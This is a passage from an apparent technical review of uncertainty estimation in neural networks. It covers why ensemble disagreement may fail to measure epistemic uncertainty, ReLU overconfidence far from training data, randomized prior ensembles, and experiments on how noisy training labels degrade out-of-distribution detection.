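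Ordinary data can also increase epistemic uncertainty. Young simulated two candidate Gaussian processes that behave identically between −3 and 3, where all the observations lay, but have different amplitudes outside that range. At x = 4, the mutual information between the candidate and the value to be predicted rose from 0.0115 nats with two observations to 0.0145 with 32. Extra observations sharpen each candidate's prediction at x = 4, which makes the two predictions easier to tell apart. The increase is small compared with the maximum for two candidates, which is 0.693 nats.

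This suggests a test of whether ordinary data carry information about which candidate is right. If they carry none, epistemic uncertainty cannot fall as they accumulate, so a significant fall is grounds for rejecting that hypothesis. In simulations, the test rejected it in all ten runs where the data carried such information and in none of the ten where they didn't. But the test uses the true uncertainty, which can't be computed without a list of all the candidates, and nobody has such a list for an ordinary image classifier.

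### Models that agree because training worked

In the version of the example with 90 percent reliable labels, an ensemble that represented the uncertainty about J correctly would be divided at X = 1, with half its members giving label 1 a probability of 0.9 and half giving it 0.1. Young proves that successful training can produce an ensemble without this split.

| Members' predictions at X = 1 | Total (nats) | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
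|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| All 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Averaged over both values of J, the cross-entropy loss is lowest only at a prediction of 0.5, so every network that reaches the minimum predicts 0.5, whatever its starting weights. The ensemble members agree perfectly, and the mutual information computed from their predictions is zero, although the true value is 0.368. Varying the random seed shows what other models the training procedure could have returned, but not what else could be true of the world.

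In the accompanying experiment, the mutual information of eight-member ensembles fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, averaged over ten repeats. The early value was closer to the true value only by chance, because it came from the random starting weights.

Total entropy is correct here, but it can't show that the input is unfamiliar. The two labels are equally likely at X = 0, so a good model has a total entropy of 0.693 nats there as well. Only the epistemic term could distinguish the unfamiliar input from the noisy familiar ones, and the ensemble's estimate of that term is zero.

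The training in this experiment was unusual, though, because each network learned from many small datasets, each with its own J. The input was a dataset of 12 labels from X = 0, and the target was a label from X = 1. The networks therefore learned from many labels at X = 1, but none from the J in question. Some real predictors are also trained this way. An ordinary deep ensemble trains on a single dataset, and if that dataset contains nothing from X = 1, the training loss does not depend on the prediction there. No single best prediction exists, so the theorem does not apply.

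### Models that disagree because they started differently

Young's other theorem is closer to the ordinary case. It concerns linear regression with no noise and more weights than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Each ensemble member starts from random weights with standard deviation α, and gradient descent adjusts them until the member fits every example.

The smallest case has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 0) and label 3. The prediction is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. Gradient descent moves the first weight to 3 but never changes the second, which has no effect on the training error. For the new input (0, 1), the prediction is the second weight's random starting value. The ensemble members' predictions for this input therefore have the same standard deviation as the starting weights,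 α, which the engineer could have set to 0.1 or 10 before seeing any data.

In general, the variance of the members' predictions at an input x is α²‖Px‖², where Px is the part of x perpendicular to all the training inputs. A Bayesian who assumed the true weights came from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ would compute a variance of τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the Bayesian's, and this ratio can be any positive number.

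Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 training examples and ensembles of 256 members, at starting scales from about 0.03 to 10. The median relative error was 1.9 percent. A variance estimated from 256 members has a relative standard error of about 9 percent, and averaging ten repeats lowers this error to about 3 percent, so the formula matched the ensembles as well as one could expect. The ensemble gave the Bayesian variance only where α equaled τ.

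For an alarm, this is less damaging than it sounds. The factor (α/τ)² is the same for every input, so disagreement ranks inputs exactly as the Bayesian variance would, and the AUROC is the same. Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty. In this example that is true of its size but not of its ranking. (The ranking could also be wrong if the Bayesian expected some weights to be larger than others.)

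The size of the disagreement still matters if one compares it with a fixed threshold or adds it to a noise term. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, making the starting weights ten times smaller would cut a disagreement of 0.5 to 0.05 and the total standard deviation from 0.51 to 0.11, barely above the noise.

### Which case an ordinary ensemble resembles

Young places practical ensembles between the two extremes because engineers stop training after a limited time and tune the starting scale. Away from the training data, these ensembles should resemble the linear case more closely, because the training loss does little to constrain predictions there. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* also studies models with more parameters than data, and likewise distinguishes ensemble variance from established notions of uncertainty.

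 The 2024 analysis makes very few assumptions about how the models' random features are distributed, because stronger ones can hide the difference.

Experiments confirm that a network's starting weights still affect it after training. In *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022) separated two sources of randomness in an ensemble. The first is the function each network computes before training, which they removed by subtracting it from the trained network's output. The second is how each network responds to training, which they removed by training all members from the same weights and adding a different untrained random function to each.

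The starting weights affect even the ranking of inputs in real networks, and whether they help depends on the network and the data. For small networks trained on handwritten digits, subtracting the initial function lowered the AUROC on pictures of clothes from 0.974 to 0.924, while removing the randomness in the response raised it to 0.988. Neither change would have mattered if training had erased the starting point. On a much larger image classifier, subtracting the initial function improved detection on most of the OOD datasets, although the threshold for calling a difference significant was lenient (p < 0.2).

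Ensemble members disagree less when they share part of their training. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models that shared the early part of a training run and then continued separately, with the remaining text in different orders. Their fitted formula implies that models separated halfway through disagree about 63 percent less than fully independent models. Pairs that shared a trained network and differed only in small sets of added weights (LoRA adapters) disagreed a further two to four times less. These ensembles take less compute, but their members agree more because of their shared training, regardless of how much uncertainty the data leave. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes how disagreement can also collapse as the individual models grow.

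### Errors that all members share

If every member makes the same mistake, their disagreement does not reveal it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain where the mistake goes instead. A common kind of regression network outputs a mean m and a variance v for each input, and training minimises the average of

(y − m)²/(2v) + ½ ln v

For a given predicted mean m, the best predicted variance v is the average squared distance between the labels and m. If the true mean is f and the true noise variance is σ², that average is σ² + (f − m)². The squared error of the predicted mean therefore counts as noise.

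Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and all five members predict a mean that is 0.5 too high. Each learns a variance of 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, or a standard deviation of 0.51. The members agree, so the epistemic estimate is zero. The total is the same as for an input where the noise is 0.1 and the members disagree by 0.5, but when they share the error, all of it counts as aleatoric. An engineer who ignored the aleatoric term because the training data were noisy would miss this error. The total includes the error only where there are training labels.

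Jiménez and colleagues tested this on a curve that oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. The deep ensembles smoothed over the oscillations and modelled them as noise, and their members disagreed little about them. With 100 training points, the ensemble's prediction was off by 0.147 on average because of bias, which implies an average squared error of at least 0.022. Its epistemic variance was 0.007, a third of that. With 500 points, the average error from bias fell to 0.100 and the epistemic variance to 0.004, so the members agreed more closely although their prediction was still biased.

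Members of a deep ensemble also share their training data, so their disagreement does not show how the prediction would change with a different sample. To measure this, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new datasets and trained ten networks on each. With 100 points per dataset, the variance across all 200 networks was 0.041, about six times the ensemble's estimate. The ensemble's estimate was still too low when each member was trained on a random subset of the original data.

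They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. That advice suits deep ensembles, but not every method they tested. The Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network, gave a variance of 4.2 with 100 points, a hundred times the reference value. Even if its estimates are too small, an ensemble that measures only the effect of random seeds may still rank inputs in roughly the right order, because the variance due to seeds and the variance due to the choice of dataset were strongly correlated across inputs.

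Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made a similar split for language models using the loss, which is the cross-entropy of the next word or character. Some loss is unavoidable because text is not fully predictable. Averaging the members' predictions removes part of the avoidable loss. The researchers call this part visible because it comes from disagreement. The rest of the avoidable loss is invisible and includes errors the members share. For example, if the unavoidable loss is 2.0 nats, the members average 2.5 and the ensemble reaches 2.4, disagreement accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.5 nats of avoidable loss.

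Even so, disagreement between the larger public models identified the passages where a better model could improve predictions most, and did so better than entropy. The comparison used one reference model per family, so it would not have counted errors that the reference shared with the ensemble.

### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier can become more certain as an input moves away from its training data. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) explains why this can happen in networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. If one feature keeps growing, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves, where every logit changes at a constant rate.

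The softmax depends on the differences between logits. When each logit changes at a constant rate with distance, the difference between any two grows without limit unless their rates are equal. If three logits start at zero and change by 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 per unit of distance, the highest class probability is 0.73 at a distance of 10, 0.993 at 50 and 0.99995 at 100, although no data support this certainty.

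In an ensemble, each member's prediction converges to a single class in this way, and Ulmer and Cinà prove that entropy, variance and mutual information all approach fixed values. Past a certain point, moving an input ten times farther away barely changes its score. The fixed values depend on the slope of each network's outermost linear piece, and they need not be low. If all members of a five-member ensemble converge to the same class, the mutual information is zero, but if three converge to one class and two to another, it is 0.67 nats. With M members, it can never exceed log M.

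The proof assumes that every feature affects every logit in the outer region, and that the input moves along one feature at a time. On a toy dataset, Ulmer and Cinà found that about 6 percent of the plotted points violated the first assumption. Scores also kept changing along the boundaries between classes. They left open whether the result holds for GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU that many language models use.

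The theorem also describes a limit, infinitely far from the training data, that some inputs cannot approach. Pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far a photograph can be from the training photographs. A table of hospital data can come closer to this limit, because a laboratory value recorded in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large.

### Ensembles that sample from the posterior

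The main defence of ensembles is that they can be built so that their members disagree by the right amount. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for linear models with normally distributed noise and a normal prior. Each member gets its own random draw of weights from the prior and its own copy of the training labels with fresh noise added. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the prior draw. The member's trained weights are then an exact sample from the posterior, the distribution of weights that remain plausible given the data.

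Estimating a single unknown number shows why both kinds of randomness are necessary. If the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1 and there are n measurements, each member's estimate is the sum of its n noisy labels and its prior draw, divided by n + 1. Each of these n + 1 terms has variance 1 across members, so the variance of the estimates is (n + 1)/(n + 1)² = 1/(n + 1), which is the posterior variance.

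| What differs between members | Variance with no data | Variance with four measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Added label noise | 0 | 0.16 |
| Prior draw | 1 | 0.04 |
| Both | 1 | 0.20 |
| Exact posterior, for comparison | 1 | 0.20 |

An ordinary deep ensemble trains every member on the same labels, and any penalty usually pulls all the weights towards zero. In this example, its members would be identical. In a large network, different starting weights make the members disagree, but the amount of disagreement need not reflect any prior.

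For neural networks, Osband and colleagues add a fixed random network to each ensemble member and train the rest of the member so that the sum fits the data. Where there is training data, the trainable part compensates for the random part. Elsewhere, the differences between the random parts remain, so the members disagree. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that this method no longer gives exact posterior samples when the model is nonlinear.

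He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, derive an exact result for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. In that limit, one kernel describes how the networks' outputs vary before training, and another describes how training changes them. Because the two kernels differ, a standard deep ensemble does not sample from any Gaussian process posterior. Adding a suitable fixed random function to each member removes the mismatch by supplying the missing variance. He and colleagues also prove that the modified ensembles make more conservative predictions than standard ones.

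Young does not dispute any of this, and presents the linear theorem as the case where the starting weights are not matched to a prior. The members of a suitable ensemble would also still disagree at X = 1 in the two-region example, provided that the ensemble's prior allowed for both values of J. But someone has to choose that prior, and data from X = 0 cannot show whether it is right at X = 1. The method also needs the noise variance to add the right amount of noise to the labels, and that variance is hard to know when wrong labels are more common for some inputs than for others.

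### From constructed cases to deployed networks

These counterexamples show that further assumptions about the training and the data are needed to claim that disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, or that more data will remove the disagreement. They do not show how often real networks violate those assumptions. The true value of 0.368 nats is known only because Young chose the distribution of J. Nobody knows the corresponding distribution for a classifier of photographs, so nobody can compute the error in its ensemble's estimate.

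The proofs do offer a mechanism to look for, and an experiment with a simulated robot found a related one. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict what happens when a robot pushes a block, using data with a single friction setting. They then made the floor slippery. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal value, while disagreement between the networks fell to 0.77 times its normal value. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of normal runs went off in 2 percent of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13 percent.

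The networks received three successive frames, so they could have used the block's motion to detect the change. When Khan and Šiljak hid the motion by replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one, the prediction error changed by less than 3 percent. With only one friction setting in the training data, the networks had learned to predict without the motion. They all lacked the same information, so nothing made them disagree. A published model of the same design also barely used the motion.

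This is a case of concept shift, not of an unfamiliar input like X = 1. The experiment covers only one task and three briefly trained networks. On ordinary inputs, the same ensemble's disagreement was informative about the error one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Khan and Šiljak suggest checking whether a model's inputs allow it to identify the quantity that might change before relying on disagreement as an alarm. This check requires naming the quantity in advance, and the next change may involve something else that never varied in the training data.

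## Experiments with noisy training labels

In theory, training on wrong labels can keep a network from detecting unfamiliar inputs. To measure how much this happens in practice, researchers corrupt the labels of a dataset, train a network on them, and compare its detection of unfamiliar inputs with that of a network trained on clean labels.

### Early tests of dropout and ensembles

Most work on noisy labels has measured only accuracy. Goel and Chen (2021), in *On the Robustness of Monte Carlo Dropout Trained with Noisy Labels*, changed 35 percent of the training labels for handwritten digits and small photographs, then trained networks with and without Monte Carlo dropout. The networks with dropout classified new images more accurately. Goel and Chen attribute this to dropout leaving fewer units active, which slows the memorisation of wrong labels. They did not test whether the spread of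 the dropout predictions could flag unfamiliar images.

*Towards Robust Uncertainty Estimation in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports datasets on which wrong labels barely changed test accuracy but made the uncertainty estimates "completely absurd". The tests covered Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles under uniform noise, and out-of-distribution detection became significantly worse as the noise rate rose, according to the summary by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues. Measuring disagreement between models therefore did not avoid the problem. Cleaning the data before training helped to some extent.

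*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2022) explains how a model can remain accurate even when its uncertainty estimates become unreliable. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Some researchers instead use robust losses, which are designed so that wrong labels do not change which class the network predicts.

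The absolute error 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the training label, illustrates this drawback. Suppose 60 percent of the labels for a certain kind of photograph are "shirt" and the rest are spread over nine other classes. The average loss is lowest when the network puts all its probability on "shirt", which is the right answer if the other labels are errors. But the network would be just as certain if the photographs were ambiguous and only 60 percent of them showed shirts, so its confidence no longer distinguishes clear pictures from ambiguous ones. Lindsten (2022) adds that the robust losses studied there are robust only in the limit of unlimited data and can still overfit to wrong labels, and sees little theoretical reason to prefer them to strictly proper losses.

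### Twenty detectors on 396 classifiers

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran the first large study of post-hoc detectors under label noise. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and about 25,000 training pictures from the clothing collection, all of which have both clean labels and real noisy ones. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes that can also be grouped into 20. Three people labelled each CIFAR-10 picture. The error rate is 9 percent when the majority label is used, 17 percent when one of the three is picked at random, and 40 percent when the worst is always used.

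For each of the six sets of real noisy labels, they made two artificial sets with the same error rate. One had uniform noise. The other had class-dependent noise that matched how often annotators confused each pair of classes, but the mislabeled images were chosen at random. With the four clean sets, this made 22 sets of training labels. They trained three types of network on each set, from three random starting points, and saved each network at its best validation accuracy and again at the end of training, which gave 396 classifiers (22 × 3 × 3 × 2). Only the labels differed between the clean and noisy versions of a training run.

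They then applied 20 detectors to every classifier and tested them on seven OOD datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, satellite images, food, products sold online and a few ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, a label error rate of 9 percent lowered the median AUROC over all detectors and classifiers by more than 5 percent. The next table gives the AUROC of the best classifier for each set of labels with two of the detectors, softmax confidence and nearest-neighbour distance. The second detector compares the network's internal features for a picture with those of the training pictures.

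| Training data and error rate | Softmax: clean | Real noise | Uniform noise | Neighbour distance: clean | Real noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 9% | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Clothing, 38% | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

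Much of the loss for softmax confidence comes from ID errors. The AUROC over all ID pictures is a weighted average:

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(errors)

Here a is the classifier's accuracy, and the two terms measure how well the detector separates OOD pictures from the ID pictures that the classifier gets right and from those it gets wrong. If the terms are 0.92 and 0.5, the overall AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.75 when accuracy drops from 95 to 60 percent, even though neither term changes.

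For softmax confidence, the AUROC for separating OOD inputs from ID errors was about chance in the median and hardly depended on the classifier's accuracy. Earlier studies had found that more accurate classifiers detect OOD inputs better, and some researchers concluded that improving the classifier is the way to improve detection. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that a more accurate classifier may just make fewer errors for the detector to confuse with OOD inputs. In the study's supplement, 16 of the 20 detectors were better at finding ID errors than OOD images, and for most the gap widened with noisy labels. These results suggest that softmax confidence and related scores detect classification errors better than they detect novel inputs.

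Only four detectors had a median AUROC of at least 0.6 on ID errors, and none of the other 16 exceeded 0.55. All four use the network's internal features to measure how far an input departs from the training data, so they depend less on which class the network predicts. On the clothing images with real label noise, one of the four reached 0.95 with its best classifier, compared with 0.66 for softmax confidence. But two of the four worked well only with one type of network and often did worse than chance with the others.

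Common remedies had mixed effects. Almost all detectors worked better on the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy than on the final one, which fits the earlier finding that stopping early limits memorisation. However, choosing that checkpoint required clean validation labels. Temperature scaling fitted to validation labels made softmax confidence a slightly worse detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tried a harder and more realistic task. A network pretrained on ImageNet learned half the species in a bird dataset, or half the models in an aircraft dataset, and the detectors had to flag the other half. Uniform noise again pushed the AUROC towards 0.5, both on ID errors and overall.

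### Why uniform noise did more harm than real noise

At the same rate of label errors, most detectors performed best with real annotation errors and worst with uniform noise. Accuracy was comparable for all the kinds of noise, so the number of classification errors does not explain the difference. The overlap argument implies the opposite, that uneven noise should hurt most, because uniform noise that the network has learned exactly does not change the ranking by confidence.

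The proposed explanation comes from the highest logit for each picture, whose distribution Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared across classifiers trained on the clothing pictures. With uniform noise, the highest logits for ID pictures were low and varied little. They were higher and varied more when the errors were concentrated on certain classes or kinds of picture. If errors fall at random, a network cannot learn which pictures to be unsure about, so it becomes less confident about all of them. If the errors follow a pattern, it can stay confident where the labels are reliable.

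In the overlap formula, uniform noise moves the ID mean closer to the OOD mean, while concentrated noise widens the ID distribution. Either type can be the more harmful one. Suppose 20 percent of labels are wrong. If the errors are uniform, a network that has learned the noise rate has a confidence of 0.8 on every ID image. If the errors all fall in one half of the images, its confidence is 0.6 on that half and 1.0 on the other.

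| Confidence on OOD pictures | AUROC with uniform noise | AUROC with concentrated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |

The table uses the same OOD confidence for both kinds of noise. A network that had learned uniform noise exactly could not reach 0.9, because it would never assign any label a probability above 0.8. The second row therefore requires a network whose confidence falls less on OOD images than on ordinary ones. Trained networks must behave somewhat like this, since learning the noise exactly would leave the AUROC for softmax confidence unchanged.

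Estimation error is one possible cause, because finite data widen the distribution of ID scores even when the noise is uniform. Memorisation is a less obvious one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which networks memorised real annotation errors more readily than artificial class-dependent ones, but the real errors did less harm here. Where real errors fall probably matters too. Many are reasonable guesses about ambiguous pictures, which a classifier would be unsure about even with clean labels. Uniform noise also makes the network less sure of clear pictures.

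In *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) also found this ordering on CIFAR-10. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 with clean labels and 0.85 when annotators had mislabelled 40 percent of the images. With uniform noise, the AUROC was 0.83 at a rate of only 30 percent and 0.74 at 50 percent. A detector that used the distance to the nearest training images scored almost the same with 40 percent human noise (0.93) as with 30 percent uniform noise (0.92).

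The clothing pictures are an exception. Among the best classifiers for each set of labels, 15 of the 20 detectors had a lower median AUROC over the seven OOD datasets with the shopping websites' real errors than with uniform noise. With the mean, which the supplement reports, the count drops to 9 of 20, so which kind of noise looks worse depends on the average used. Softmax confidence did worse with the real errors by both the median and the mean. The logit evidence comes from classifiers trained on these same clothing pictures, so it cannot by itself explain why uniform noise was worse on the other datasets. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend uniform noise for testing the worst case. It is a demanding test, but these results show that natural errors can be worse.

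### Training methods designed for wrong labels

Specialised training methods can recover most of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. DivideMix, for instance, treats pictures with a low training loss as correctly labelled and the others as unlabelled. Mao and colleagues tested whether seven such methods also restore OOD detection, without using any OOD data for training or for choosing a threshold. Their main score was the energy, −ln Σ exp(logit), which is high when all the logits are low. The methods ranked in almost the same order when softmax confidence or entropy was used instead.

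The table shows results on CIFAR-100 with 50 percent uniform noise. Near-OOD images come from the closely related CIFAR-10, and far-OOD images come from five unrelated datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 79.3% | 0.761 | 0.639 |
| UNICON | 77.6% | 0.757 | 0.761 |
| PSSCL | 77.0% | 0.774 | 0.732 |
| DivideMix | 75.6% | 0.768 | 0.604 |
| LongReMix | 75.5% | 0.762 | 0.725 |
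| RRL | 74.6% | 0.478 | 0.566 |

The seventh method, L2B, reached only 58 percent accuracy, too low for a fair comparison. Mao and colleagues stress that near-OOD AUROC ranges from 0.478 to 0.774 among the other six, which have similar accuracy. Almost all of that range is due to RRL, since the remaining five score between 0.757 and 0.774. The far-OOD results are better evidence that more accurate methods are not necessarily better at detection, because the scores are spread out across the methods and ProMix, the most accurate, ranks only fourth.

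Mao and colleagues trace the failures to ID images that the model misclassifies with low confidence, which receive the same scores as OOD images. They call this "uncertainty collapse". On CIFAR-10 with 20 percent noise, energy separated far-OOD images from confident errors with an AUROC of about 0.9, but from unconfident errors with an AUROC of only 0.5. On CIFAR-100 with 50 percent noise, the AUROC for unconfident errors was 0.2, so a random OOD image usually scored as more in-distribution than a random unconfident error. Part of the gap between confident and unconfident errors is expected, because low confidence and high energy usually occur together.

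When Mao and colleagues trained DivideMix on noisy instead of clean labels, the AUROC for separating misclassified in-distribution images from out-of-distribution (OOD) images fell from about 0.71 to 0.50. The classifier trained on noisy labels made fewer errors, so a larger number of errors cannot explain the drop. Mao and colleagues conclude that noisy training changes where the errors lie relative to OOD inputs. But the two classifiers made different errors. If the classifier trained on noisy labels made its errors on the most ambiguous images, those images would resemble OOD images more for that reason alone. Comparing both classifiers on the same images would settle this.

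The clean-label value also differs from the earlier result for softmax confidence, which was near chance on ID errors regardless of the classifier's accuracy. The studies do not directly contradict each other, because their training methods and scores differ, but they leave open how much of the confusion exists without added noise.

As a repair, Mao and colleagues tried virtual margin regularisation. The host training method selects a batch of pictures whose labels it trusts. The repair then generates artificial feature vectors in the sparse regions around and between the classes, and an extra loss term trains the network to give them a higher energy than the trusted pictures. At test time the score is still the ordinary energy. They demonstrated it mainly with PSSCL on CIFAR-10:

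| Noise in the training labels | Far-OOD AUROC before | After | FPR95 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20% | 0.934 | 0.958 | 24.0% | 18.3% |
| Uniform, 50% | 0.923 | 0.959 | 26.4% | 19.6% |
| Uniform, 80% | 0.878 | 0.910 | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Class-dependent, 40% | 0.875 | 0.937 | 33.8% | 22.3% |

OOD is the positive class for FPR95. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.2 points. The gains are consistent, but PSSCL already detected far-OOD images well on this dataset. Mao and colleagues report no results for the repair on CIFAR-100, where detection was much worse. They say the repair helps less with near-OOD images.

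On datasets with natural label errors, the most accurate method was sometimes also the best at detection. On Food-101N, a collection of food photographs with noisy labels, RRL had the highest accuracy (85 percent) and the highest AUROC (0.977), although it did worst on CIFAR-100. Even on Food-101N, accuracy and AUROC were only loosely related, since the least accurate method (57 percent) still had an AUROC of 0.942. On Animal-10N, a similar collection of animal photographs, UNICON had the highest AUROC (0.872), but its accuracy was 72 percent, 12 points below the best.

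Most of these numbers come from single training runs, so small differences between methods mean little. Some of the CIFAR-10 results with human labels also look like copying errors. Five of six methods have exactly the same AUROC for two different sets of labels, although their accuracies differ. The repair's largest reported gain, from 0.826 to 0.962, starts from one of these repeated values.

Al Azad and Ibrahim found that correcting the training loss can help with artificial label noise but not with human label noise. The correction estimates how often each true class receives each wrong label and adjusts the loss accordingly. On CIFAR-10, the correction with a nearest-neighbour detector reached an AUROC of 0.95 at 30 percent uniform noise and 0.93 at 50 percent, compared with 0.92 and 0.84 for ordinary training with a similar detector. At 40 percent human noise, the AUROC was lower with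 the correction (0.90) than without it (0.93). A likely reason is that the correction assumes the same error rates for every picture of a class, which is true of uniform noise but not of human mistakes. Their own method also removes the part of each picture's features that does not fit a few patterns common to the batch. It reached 0.94 with human noise, slightly above ordinary training.

### When better accuracy means worse accuracy elsewhere

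Engineers often choose between models by their accuracy on familiar data, because models that do better there usually also do better on shifted data. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label noise can reverse it. The paper studies shifted inputs that still belong to known classes but have changed in other ways, so a correct answer still exists.

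Their explanation divides the features of an input into signal, which determines the label, and nuisance, which does not. Because the signal cannot explain a wrong label, a model that fits every training label must use nuisance features to distinguish mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones. This may do little harm on data similar to the training set, but if the nuisance features shift, they can change which class the model predicts.

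Suppose a linear classifier uses 100 nuisance features, each with a weight of 0.02. If every feature shifts by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.02 × 0.25 × 100 = 0.5. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the typical change is only 0.05. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error after such a shift. The bound grows with the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, provided that the shift opposes the learned weights and many examples lie close to the decision boundary.

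The reversal also appeared in an experiment with more than 400 networks trained on satellite photographs, in which the type of building or site was strongly associated with the region of the world. With clean labels, networks that were more accurate on familiar photographs were also more accurate on photographs taken later. When half the labels were wrong and the networks fitted all of them, those that were more accurate on familiar photographs did worse on the later ones. Among networks that did not fit all the wrong labels, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller size, the relation was still positive but weaker. Without the association between region and label, training on noisy labels left almost no relation between the two accuracies. The reversal therefore required wrong labels, memorisation and a misleading feature together.

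When some training labels are wrong, more training data can reduce accuracy under distribution shift. Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, then flipped 20 percent of the training labels. As the dataset grew, it contained more wrong labels for the classifier to fit, and the classifier used more nuisance features. Its accuracy rose on familiar data but fell on shifted data. With clean labels, accuracy rose on both.

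This result depends on how they constructed the shift. They first trained the classifier, then moved almost every nuisance feature against the sign of its learned weight, which is close to the worst possible choice. When they changed the shift to be almost unrelated to the weights, the usual positive relation returned. A natural shift is unlikely to oppose hundreds of arbitrary weights at once. It may well oppose the weight on a single misleading feature, such as the region in the satellite photographs, but they did not vary the amount of data in that experiment. The simulation shows that more noisy data can make a model worse on shifted inputs, but not that this is common.

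Sanyal and colleagues measured accuracy but not predictive uncertainty, and their mechanism gives little reason to expect uncertainty to rise when a shift causes errors. In a two-class logistic classifier, a score of 1 means a probability of 0.73 for the preferred class. If a shift lowers the score by 2, to −1, the other class has a probability of 0.73. The prediction is now wrong, but its entropy is the same.

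### From image benchmarks to natural data

Injected noise is useful mainly because only the labels change while the pictures, networks and training procedure stay the same, so any loss of detection must come from the labels. The test labels are also clean, so researchers can identify the ID errors. These experiments show that wrong labels alone can make unfamiliar pictures harder to detect. They are less reliable for predicting how large the loss will be on other data, or which detector or training method will work best there. For example, the usual ordering of noise types reversed on the clothing pictures for many detectors, and RRL went from worst on CIFAR-100 to best on the food pictures.

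Even the "real" noise in these benchmarks is partly artificial. The 40 percent error rate on CIFAR-10 comes from deliberately keeping the worst of three answers, whereas a majority vote gives 9 percent. CIFAR-10 also contains few ambiguous pictures, because its creators chose photographs in which the main object is easy to identify. Where experts disagree, as they often do with medical images, the correct label for many images would be uncertain even if nobody made a mistake.

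Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also test only errors within the list of classes, such as a sweater labelled as a hoodie. A collection scraped from the web may contain pictures that belong to no class, and a network trained on a plate of food labelled "shirt" may be less likely to flag food as unfamiliar. Noise in the inputs, such as from an inaccurate sensor, and noise in the measured quantity that a regression model predicts are separate problems.

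The measured effect of label noise also depends partly on the choice of unfamiliar images. Most of the benchmarks test whether a classifier trained on animals or clothes can detect digits, textures or satellite images as unfamiliar. According to the supplement, label noise tended to reduce detection performance most on the OOD datasets that were easiest to detect with clean labels. To measure the loss for a particular application, engineers need realistic examples of unfamiliar inputs and a sample of ordinary ones with carefully checked labels. Without the checked labels, they cannot tell whether the detector can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones that the model misclassifies.

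## Experiments that try to separate noise from ignorance

If noisy labels raise the total uncertainty of ordinary inputs, one remedy is to flag inputs based on epistemic uncertainty alone. With the entropy split, this means scoring each input by its mutual information, so that an input is flagged only when the models disagree about it.

Early support came from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier confidently wrong. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) argued that total entropy does not distinguish altered images from merely ambiguous ones, but that mutual information can, because it is zero when all the models agree that an image is ambiguous. They illustrated this with handwritten digits and photographs of cats and dogs. They also showed cases where Monte Carlo dropout failed,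 and proposed ensembles of probabilistic models instead. Later studies used more methods and larger datasets to test whether the two parts measure different things.

### Two parts that rise and fall together

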